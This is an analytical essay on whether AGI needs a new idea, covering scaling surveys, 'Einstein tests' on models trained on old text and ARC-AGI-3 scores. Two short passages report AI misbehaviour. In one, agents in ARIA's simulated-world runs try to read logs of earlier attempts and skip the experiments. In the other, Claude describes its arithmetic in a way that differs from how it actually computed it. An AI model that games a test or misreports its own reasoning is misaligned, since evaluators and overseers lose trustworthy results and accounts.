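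Hassabis's standard is nearly as demanding. He thinks an AGI must be able to do everything human minds can do, including inventing something like general relativity, and he told Kantrowitz in January that existing systems were nowhere near this. The mathematical results since then don't clearly refute him, because he distinguishes solving a conjecture from coming up with one. Yet the breakthroughs he lists are continual learning, better memory and longer-term planning. It isn't obvious why a machine with a better memory would come up with general relativity, unless such discoveries come from ordinary abilities used for a long time. Hassabis may well believe this, and it largely fits Arne Dietrich's view of creativity.

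### How many people doubt scaling?

In the January interview, Hassabis said that if pushed, he would side with those who think one or two big innovations are still missing. By May he was giving even odds on that, according to *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断*. The shift is too small to count as a change of mind. In January he also said he expected AGI in five to ten years.

Sam Altman seemed to go further in early 2026. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes him: "I bet there is another new architecture to find". Altman thought it could be as big a gain over transformers as transformers were over LSTMs, the design they replaced. Dubach gives nearly identical wording, so the quotation is probably accurate.

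Marcus's headline, though, goes further than the quoted words. Altman was telling students where to look for a breakthrough, with AI's help, and he didn't say in that quote what AGI needs. At what appears to be the same talk, he told them that anyone then in their second year would "graduate into a world with AGI in it" (The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026)), which means about 2028. He can consistently believe that a better design exists and that AGI will arrive without it.

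The transformer saved a lot of computation, so his comparison also suggests another such saving more than a new understanding of intelligence. AI systems have so far helped with smaller gains. Dubach describes an agent that repeatedly changed a small model's training code and tested the result. It found about 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to reach a target by 11%.

Dubach also argues that mathematicians have proved a limit on what transformers can do, but the results he cites don't establish that scaling will fail. One shows that exact attention must take much more computation as texts get longer, which is a limit on efficiency. Another shows that a language model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes make up facts, but this is true of any architecture, so replacing the transformer wouldn't prevent it.

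A survey of 475 people gives better evidence that doubts about scaling are widespread. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran it for a report on the future of the field. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because people chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered questions on reasoning, for example, and 31% answered questions on AI with a physical body. About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. They answered no later than early 2025, when models trained to reason at length were only months old. The survey is good evidence that many researchers doubted scaling then,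 but it can't show how many still do.

Many of the doubters probably had engineering gaps in mind rather than Deutsch's philosophical one. Among those who answered the survey's reasoning questions, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report's expert panel pointed to weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and reasoning about causes.

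### Was reasoning a new idea?

It is unclear what "scaling current approaches" includes. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Both people who had predicted that AI needed a new idea and people who had predicted that scale would be enough could cite o1 as evidence that they were right.

The case for calling it scaling is that its methods were old. Researchers had used reinforcement learning for decades, and had shown in 2022 that language models do better at many problems when they write out the steps. OpenAI applied more computation to both, which fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson.

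Training models to reason by writing down intermediate results was arguably a new idea, because making GPT-4 bigger would not have produced the method. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it produces the next token. Writing down intermediate results lets it take as many steps as the problem needs, but somebody had to find a way to train models to do this well.

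Even scaling was once a new idea. Altman told the students that OpenAI began with "one idea", that making deep learning bigger seemed to matter, and that this idea was very unpopular at the time. Sutskever told Patel that when somebody finds a better way to use computation, it becomes "a little bit ambiguous" whether to call that scaling.

Asking how much more computation the old method would need to match the new one would make the question less a matter of taste. If the training budget grows fourfold a year, it grows about a millionfold in ten years. A change could then count as a conceptual breakthrough if the old method would need more than a million times the computation to match it, or could never match it. The limit is arbitrary, but both sides could agree on it before seeing the results. The transformer was not a breakthrough by this test, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that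 it reduced the computation needed only 352-fold.

The case is much less clear for reasoning. Models that couldn't write out their reasoning had a time horizon of about three minutes, doubling roughly once a year. With reasoning and tools, Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or about 320 times as long. At that rate, models without written reasoning would need a little over eight years to reach 16 hours.

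If extra computation alone caused the yearly doubling, those eight years would equal about a 100,000-fold increase in computation, and reasoning would not count as a breakthrough. If better methods also cut the computation needed to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, matching reasoning with computation alone would take nearly a billionfold increase, and reasoning would easily count as a breakthrough. The two sets of tasks are also very different, so neither figure is very reliable. A proper test would be to train models without reasoning at several sizes and extend the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did for LSTMs.

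The test shows only whether scale could replace a change, so a change that passes may already have been discovered. Continual learning passes because a model with frozen weights won't learn anything lasting, whatever its size. But the solution may turn out to be a known method, such as elastic weight consolidation, made to work in a bigger model.

### How long might an idea take?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI could be close even if it needs a new idea, contrary to a common assumption. He treats AI methods as a family tree and asks how far back AGI and today's language models will share an ancestor. The brain is a neural network, so he expects AGI to be one too, probably trained by deep learning. He points out that even LeCun wants to replace only the most recent branches.

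To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. When he wrote, transformers were nine years old and modern deep learning was 16, so he expects the next advance as big as transformers in nine years and the next as big as deep learning in 16. He gives a 25% chance that the smaller advance comes within three years, and the same chance that the larger one comes within five.

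The arithmetic is right. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between two discoveries. If the last one was *a* years ago, then

chance of the next one within *t* years = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

This reaches 25% when *t* is a third of *a*, and 50% when *t* equals *a*. The formula can also be applied to things Alexander didn't include:

| | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
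|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Since training models to reason at length (2024)** | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| **Since the transformer (2017)** | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| **Since modern deep learning (2010)** | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| **Without a theory of how minds create explanations (since 1950)** | 76 | 25 years | 76 years | 228 years |

The answer depends heavily on what counts as the last big idea. People who count reasoning as a breakthrough should expect another within a couple of years, but those who see it as a form of scaling should expect a much longer wait. Alexander emphasises the early end of the range, but the same rule gives a 25% chance that the next idea as big as deep learning is at least 48 years away.

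Alexander says that growing numbers of researchers usually keep the time between advances roughly constant. His list of advances includes neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. If these are equally important and the first was in 1957, the average gap is 26.5 years. If discoveries arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of one reaches 25% after nearly eight years, compared with five under the previous assumption. Three discoveries are very little evidence for any rate, and Alexander expects AI systems to speed up the search.

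A bigger problem is that the next big idea may not be the one AGI needs. If only half of such ideas would meet that need, a 25% chance of finding one means roughly a 12.5% chance of finding the right one. That is still far too high to ignore, so Alexander is right that needing a new idea doesn't justify dismissing the risks of AGI. But the lower probability weakens his claim that the missing idea is unlikely to cause a significant delay.

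He also expects a new idea to spread quickly once someone has it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. Sutskever likewise thinks testing an idea doesn't require the largest computers, since no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. But laboratories could overlook an idea whose full value, like the transformer's, appears only at large scale. An idea would also take longer to use if it didn't run well on existing chips. Dubach attributes the transformer's success to how well it spreads work across graphics chips.

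Finally, Alexander argues that companies have little reason to change methods while scaling still works. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try proposals they already have. This is plausible for the engineering gaps, because JEPA, program search and several methods of continual learning are ready to try. It doesn't apply to the theory Deutsch thinks is missing, because nobody has yet proposed one that a company could test.

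## Testing AI by scientific discovery

Researchers can test whether a machine has created an explanation without having a theory of how minds create them. In 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed such a test, now called the Einstein test. Developers would train a model only on text written before a famous discovery and see whether it made the discovery itself. In one version the text stops in 1911, and the model has to find general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. In the other the text stops around 1901, and the model has to find special relativity, his 1905 theory of space and time.

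Telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments*, a 2026 paper on using language models to study the mind. Excluding the last century's knowledge requires training a new model from scratch on old text, which several people have done.

### Half the answer was in print by 1911

The cutoff date makes a big difference to how hard the test is. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that led him to general relativity, the equivalence principle. Someone in a small windowless lift can't tell whether it is standing on the ground or accelerating through empty space. In 1911 he used the principle to calculate how far the Sun bends starlight that grazes it, and in 1915 he corrected the result:

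1911: angle = 2GM / c²R = 0.87 arcseconds

1915: angle = 4GM / c²R = 1.75 arcseconds

Here G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. The first calculation gave exactly half the right answer because it left out the curvature of space. A model trained on everything written up to 1911 would have had that calculation and the idea behind it in its training data. It would still have to infer that matter curves space and time, and find the equations that describe how.

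In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that generative AI is good at finding patterns and improving quickly at formal proof, but can't invent new explanatory hypotheses. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. One of those assumptions was already in print in 1911, so a model tested with work published through that year wouldn't have to do all of the inventing that Zahavy thinks machines can't do.

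Zahavy also argues that Einstein had almost no errors to learn from. Newton's theory fitted the data except for a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. Zahavy thinks an AI that learns by reducing its errors would have proposed a planet too. But Einstein also had to reconcile Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, with special relativity, in which no influence can travel faster than light. A model could in principle detect that conflict just by reading.

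A 1901 cutoff gives away less. Physicists then thought of light as a wave in an invisible substance called the ether, and they were puzzled that experiments couldn't detect the Earth's motion through it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had each suggested that objects shrink in the direction they move:

length = length at rest × √(1 − v²/c²)

At its speed around the Sun, the Earth would shrink by about 6 centimetres. By 1904 Lorentz had nearly all the equations of special relativity, but he still believed in the ether. Einstein derived the equations without it, by assuming that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone in steady motion.

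| Text up to | What physicists had published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| **1901** | The shrinking of moving objects, early versions of the equations | Doing without the ether |
| **Early 1905** | Nearly all the equations of special relativity | Doing without the ether |
| **1911** | Special relativity, the equivalence principle, half the bending of light | Curved space and time |
| **1913** | A draft theory with curved space and time | The right equations |

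A judge who only compared equations might credit Lorentz with special relativity a year before Einstein. Einstein's main advance was a new account of why the equations hold, which is what Deutsch means by an explanation. Judges of an Einstein test need to decide beforehand whether they are looking for the equations or the explanation.

### A model from 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to the 1901 version. He trained a model with 3.29 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of old text, then on physics texts. He also used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about experiments that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain. His notes on one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, mention the photoelectric effect, the glow of hot objects and radioactive decay. These mostly point towards quantum theory, so Hla was testing for more than relativity.

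The results were mixed. At one point the model inferred from experiments on light that light must consist of separate pieces, and some of its answers partly resembled relativity. But it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

The answer about light is less impressive than it sounds, because Isaac Newton thought light was made of particles and people had been reading him for two centuries. Einstein's 1905 account of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, went much further:

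greatest energy of an electron = h × frequency of the light − energy needed to escape

Here h is a constant that Max Planck introduced in 1900. The equation implies that brighter light knocks out more electrons but not faster ones, while higher-frequency light knocks out faster ones. A model that had found Einstein's idea should be able to predict this. Hla gives the version a score of 0.58 on his own physics test, but the score is mainly useful for comparing it with his other versions.

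It is also unclear whether all of the training text predates 1900. Hla describes that version's starting point as a model trained on 22 billion tokens from before 1900. But in his notes on a stricter model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, he writes that the standard 22-billion-token model includes some later data. He has also trained *GPT-1905* on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905, which includes material on Lorentz's theory of electrons, so that model starts closer to the answer.

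### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a much larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. They chose that date because works published before then are out of copyright in the United States. They repeat Hassabis's question about general relativity, but talkie can't be used to answer it because its training text includes 15 years of discussion of the theory. They suggest testing such models on later inventions instead, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the abstract computer Turing described in 1936.

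So far they have tried a more modest test, in which they showed models trained on old text a few functions in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

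Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since no Python existed in 1930 for the model to copy. But with 100 attempts, a model making small random edits might well have produced the same change. The slow rise in scores as the models grew is a better reason to continue the work than any single answer.

### How later knowledge gets in

Talkie can correctly give 1933 as the year Franklin Roosevelt became president, along with some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues had filtered its training text for anachronisms, but some documents are misdated, and old books often have modern introductions. A modern editor's footnote in a Victorian physics textbook, for example, could easily mention Einstein.

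*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks. The researchers wrote questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and treated correct answers about events after the cutoff as a sign that later text had got into the training data. This should catch a badly contaminated model. It is less reassuring for an Einstein test, where even one paragraph about curved space could matter, because a model trained on that paragraph could still fail every question about later wars.

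The answer can also leak in after pretraining. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to rate talkie's replies, and after this training an earlier, smaller version wrote in lists like a modern chatbot. A judge with modern knowledge could pass on scientific ideas as well as style. If reinforcement learning rewards answers that look right to a judge who knows quantum theory, the model learns part of the theory from its scores.

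Even the choice of evidence in a prompt is a hint. Physicists in 1901 had thousands of results to think about, and most had nothing to do with relativity. A prompt that describes only the failed searches for the ether shows the model where to look. A fairer test would let the model ask for the result of any experiment that people could have done at the time, so that it has to work out which ones matter.

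Some researchers avoid using old books altogether. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without the field's usual terms, to test whether a modern model can reconstruct the solution. This test is cheap to run, but a model may recognise a famous idea despite the new wording. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, instead asks AI agents to work out the rules of simulated worlds that no textbook describes. In early runs, however, the agents sometimes tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments.

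### Too few old books

Talkie's 260 billion tokens match its 13 billion parameters under the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. By the same rule, Hla's model had about a third of the text it needed. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That would be a big improvement, but nobody expected the original ChatGPT to discover new physics. A corpus that stopped in 1901 or 1911 would also be smaller than the one they estimate.

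The text is also hard to transcribe accurately, because most of it comes from scans. When Levine and colleagues trained models on ordinary machine transcriptions, the models learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

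Language is a further problem for relativity in particular. Einstein published in German, and much of the work he built on was in German, French or Dutch. An English corpus would leave out most of this work, including his 1911 paper on starlight. The 1911 version of the test is therefore less fair, and gives the model less help than it seems to.

### Judges who know the answer

Someone who knows relativity can easily read too much into a vague sentence about time or light. They can also do some of the model's work by picking the right theory from the many it proposes, which a physicist in 1905 couldn't have done. So the model should have to choose one answer and defend it.

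Asking for a number makes the judging stricter. General relativity gives Mercury's orbit this extra turn each time the planet goes round the Sun:

extra turn = 6πGM / c²a(1 − e²)

where *a* is half the length of the orbit's long axis and *e* measures how far the orbit is from a circle. The result is about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 per century, which matches the drift that Newton's theory couldn't explain. The formula has no number in it that anyone can adjust to fit Mercury.

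Even a correct formula isn't conclusive. In 1898 a German schoolteacher, Paul Gerber, published the same formula for Mercury, derived from a flawed argument about the speed of gravity. He already knew the answer he needed, and that answer would also be in the data for any model trained on the astronomy of the time. The judges would have to read the derivation and ask for other predictions, such as the bending of starlight, which Gerber's theory gets wrong.

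### What a failure would show

For now, a model's failure on this kind of test would show very little. Perhaps a thousand physicists had university posts in 1905, and most could have read the papers Einstein read, but it was Einstein, working in a patent office, who found special relativity. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it on each attempt would still fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time.

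Elon Musk objected that passing the test would take superintelligence rather than general intelligence, according to NewsNowGR's Greek article *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He is right under most definitions of AGI, since almost no human could pass. But Hassabis wants an AGI to be able to do everything human minds can do, including what Einstein did.

Some easier tests would make a failure more informative. Experimenters could first give the model Einstein's assumptions and ask it to work out the consequences. If it can't, it lacks the mathematics, and we can't infer from its failure on the full test whether it could have come up with the assumptions. They could also use discoveries that several people made independently, such as natural selection, because those were presumably easier to make. And they could copy Levine and colleagues, who trained a "modern twin" of talkie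 with the same design but on text from the web. If the twin can't follow a textbook derivation of relativity, it makes no sense to test whether the older model can invent one.

The result of such a test also depends on how well the model writes. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on old text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they fell far behind commercial models when they had to write their own answers. A model might therefore have learned more physics than its written answers show.

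A success would be much more important. If several models found special relativity from clean text without a helpful prompt, it would be very hard to argue that language models can't come up with a concept that changes a field. Critics would rightly suspect a leak first, and the best reply would be to repeat the test with other discoveries and other collections of text. The test would still not show whether a model can choose the problem itself, as Einstein did, because the experimenters would have chosen it.

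### Altman's question to Deutsch

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman proposed a test for AGI to Deutsch. He asked whether a future GPT-8 would qualify if it solved quantum gravity, the problem of combining general relativity with quantum mechanics, and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch replied, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

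Nobody can leak the solution to an unsolved problem such as quantum gravity, because nobody has it, but that also makes it hard to know when a model has passed. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models, points out that people have already built elaborate theories of quantum gravity, such as string theory, but lack the experiments to choose between them. Quantum gravity's effects should become strong at energies around a million billion times higher than those of the largest particle collider, so direct tests may be a very long way off.

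Deutsch's yes also seems to conflict with his other statements. According to Digital Trends' *the father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person*, he thinks outputs alone can't prove intelligence, but a solution to quantum gravity and a story about how a machine found it are both outputs. He also told Sana that the first sign of AGI would be a published theory of it.

The first conflict mostly goes away if Deutsch is objecting to tests with a pass mark set in advance. He thinks nobody can list the acceptable explanations of dark matter before one exists. But he can read a new theory, ask what produced it, and conclude that creative thought is the only good explanation. People judge Einstein in much the same way. The Decoder quotes Deutsch as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story".

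The story would need checking, however. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude added 36 and 59. It worked out the rough total and the last digit separately, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. A GPT-8 could likewise invent its account of how it reached a theory of quantum gravity. Judges would have one advantage over Einstein's biographers, because developers can record every step a model writes down. The judges could compare the model's story with that record and see which ideas it had tried and why it had dropped them.

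Deutsch's remark about a published theory is harder to reconcile with his yes to Altman. If he meant that nothing a machine does can be evidence of AGI until someone has a theory, he should have said no. He was probably predicting that the theory will come first because people will need it to build the machine. In that case he could say yes and still expect never to see a GPT-8 like the one Altman described. But by saying yes he took the risk of being proved wrong, because a scaled-up language model that passed would show that the theory didn't have to come first.

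### A theory of gravity made with Astra

In November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI who is affiliated with Stanford University, released a proposed quantum theory of gravity he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) starts from a region of space and time between two events, whose edges are the paths of light leaving the first event and arriving at the second. It applies quantum mechanics to gravity on those edges, then joins regions by adding up the possible states on the boundary they share.

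His main check is a calculation in which a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, appear and disappear. The usual method expands the answer in powers of the strength of gravity and gets infinity, but he gets a finite number by doing the whole sum first. A much simpler sum shows how that can happen:

∫₁^∞ dk / [k(1 + Gk)] = ln(1 + 1/G)

If G is 0.01, the answer is about 4.6. But if you expand in powers of G before adding up, the first term is the area under 1/k, which is infinite.

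Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that the theory covers only empty space, relies at one step on an argument its author calls heuristic, and doesn't yet predict anything measurable. In Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim says it is far from a quantum theory of gravity, and the mathematician Peter Woit dismisses it as publicity for OpenAI. Another physicist, Nirmalya Kajuri, is impressed that a few months with an AI could replace what he thinks would once have taken years of calculation. Oppenheim favours a rival theory, and all three reacted within days, so it is too early to say whether the work is right.

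It wouldn't pass Altman's test even if it were. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that Astra helped with some of the calculations and proofs, and processed about 400 million tokens. Chandrasekaran had described how he divides such work in October, when discussing another project about what happens to information that falls into a black hole. The scientist picks the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter, while the agents calculate, try alternatives and check arguments. If he worked the same way here, the reasons for choosing this problem were his rather than Astra's.

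### Can a model ask a good question?

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that science needs "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed" more than an A+ student who can answer every question. He suggests testing AI for this ability by taking a discovery too recent for a model to have read about and checking whether the model starts asking the right questions without having seen the answer or the concepts behind it. He admits that how to do this is an open question.

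His version doesn't need old books, so researchers could use it on the strongest models available. But they would have to run the test soon after a discovery, because the next model will have been trained on text about it. Discoveries on the scale of relativity are also rare. Researchers would have to limit the number of questions a model could propose, or whoever picked out the good one would deserve much of the credit. Asking for five questions, ranked by importance, with a plan for investigating the first, would be a much better test of judgment.

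Marking the answers would still be hard. At 16, Einstein wondered what he would see if he chased a beam of light, and he needed ten years to find out that this was a good question. A panel of physicists in 1895 might reasonably have ranked it below a question about the properties of the ether, which turned out not to exist. Judges who know how things turned out may instead reward whatever resembles the question that succeeded and miss another that would have worked as well. Letting a model pursue its own questions for months and seeing where they lead would be slower but more reliable.

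## Tests in unfamiliar tasks, and what would refute each side

It can take years to find out whether a scientific question was a good one. Test designers can assess learning much faster by inventing a small world and timing how long a newcomer takes to work out its rules. François Chollet's ARC tests take this approach.

In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without its technical details, his formula is roughly:

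intelligence = difficulty of the new skills acquired / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Someone who learned to play chess well in a few hundred games could do better by this measure than AlphaZero, which needed millions, even if AlphaZero always beat them.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the tests, reports that for five years most AI systems scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original set of coloured-grid puzzles. Models trained to reason at length then solved most of the puzzles, and later a harder version. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, has replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

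### A game with no instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do, which shape it controls or how to win. The games wait for each move, so quick reactions don't help. They rely only on ideas people grasp early in life, such as objects persisting and bouncing, and they avoid letters, numbers and conventions like green for "go".

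One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer has to press keys and watch what moves. A shape that moves with every key press is probably the player's own, and a line of cells that stops it is probably a wall. The player then has to guess where the shape should go, and only the appearance of the next level confirms the guess. In that level, a patrol may cross a route that used to be safe.

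ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played the game tu93 when it could run code. Astra wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared the predictions with what appeared on the screen. Astra therefore built a world model of the game and corrected it while playing.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent took to finish it:

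level score = (actions a typical successful person took / actions the agent took)²

An agent that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%. An agent that beats the person can get slightly more than 100%, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of 15. Suppose an agent matches people on the first level, takes twice as many actions as they did on the next two, and gets stuck on the fourth:

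game score = (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%

Squaring penalises agents that try everything until something works. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that it also penalises useful exploration. The test therefore favours an agent that guesses the rules from the layout. An agent that stopped to find out what an irrelevant object did would lose points.

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person can finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the figure is plausible because many people gave up partway and the squared formula heavily penalizes slow play.

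### From 0.50% to 62.7%

At the March release, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. An agent would get about that score by matching people on the first level of four of the 55 games and finishing no other levels. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had reported a best score of 0.37%, for a Google model, under an earlier, stricter version of the scoring rule.

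Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model on 24 July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September. All these scores come from private games and ARC Prize's minimal harness, but the conditions changed slightly. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize rewrote its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, and didn't retest six earlier models because of the cost. The new prompt may explain some of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%, but hardly all of it.

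If OpenAI's estimate for people is about right, Astra's score of 62.7% is already higher than the average tester's, and the games were harder than the public ones. Astra's other score, 99.9%, came from a harness that used OpenAI's own memory management. At a similar setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

It was much less efficient with money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses. Chollet's formula doesn't count money, but cost matters to anyone who defines AGI by economically valuable work.

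### Memory in the model or around it

The argument over the harness began in July, when OpenAI asked why Sol, a model that could solve research problems in mathematics, did so badly at puzzle games. It found that ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 pictures. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn from what remained of the record.

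OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games and wrote about a sixth as much text.

| | Games | ARC Prize's harness | With OpenAI's memory management |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | Private, harder | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. It had tested one built at Duke University by researchers who had seen three of the games. With this harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The harness contained strategies that people had worked out, and those strategies didn't transfer.

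OpenAI's settings are different because they contain nothing about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He said harnesses custom-made for the test are off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair if testers report them clearly. ARC Prize now publishes one score from its own harness, which lets a model keep the notes it writes in its replies, and another from a setup that also keeps the model's private reasoning.

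TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* draws a harsher conclusion from the two scores, arguing that an assembled system, not the model on sale, scored 99.9%. Even with its reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% using OpenAI's memory management, well above its best score without the memory management.

That describes the product correctly, but it doesn't mean that the harness solved the games. Software that only stores and summarises a model's thoughts can't supply the rules of a maze. Sol had the same two settings and got 38.3% on easier games, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the models. The human testers also remembered their earlier moves, so the 99.9% is the fairer comparison with people.

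One odd result in ARC Prize's table fits this reading. In the minimal harness, Astra scored 17.5% with a low reasoning setting but 35.2% with reasoning off. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its reply, which that harness keeps.

Opus 5 may have had unused ability too. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia raised it from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim. Both teams presumably used the 25 public games, which they could study beforehand. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying people's moves, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence of ability.

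None of this is continual learning, because Astra's memory lasts for only one game. If it plays tu93 again without its notes, it has to learn about the patrols again.

### Scale, practice or a new idea?

Astra's training run was very large, but the timing suggests that something besides computation changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5, released about five months before Astra, scored 0.43%. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it less than doubles in five months. Still, one company can jump ahead of the trend, and scores on a test like this can rise abruptly, because an agent that explores well but never guesses the goal finishes nothing. ARC Prize noticed this pattern, and says that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

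Targeted training is another possible cause. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes how a developer could have a model generate and solve millions of puzzles like those in the earlier tests, then train it on the solutions. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in an ARC puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

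The denominator of Chollet's formula includes all of a learner's knowledge and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game. A model that had practised on a million similar games would therefore look like a fast learner. People also bring knowledge and experience from evolution and childhood to the test, but there is no agreed way to compare that with a training run.

The foundation tried to limit the problem by making the private games unlike the public ones and unlike one another. It counted two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and be less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. These differences make memorised answers useless, but general practice at working out unfamiliar games would still help.

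Results from other tests are mixed. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 at launch on a broad index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same score as the model it replaced. This would make sense if OpenAI had mainly improved a narrow set of skills. But Epoch AI's index put Astra ahead of all earlier models.

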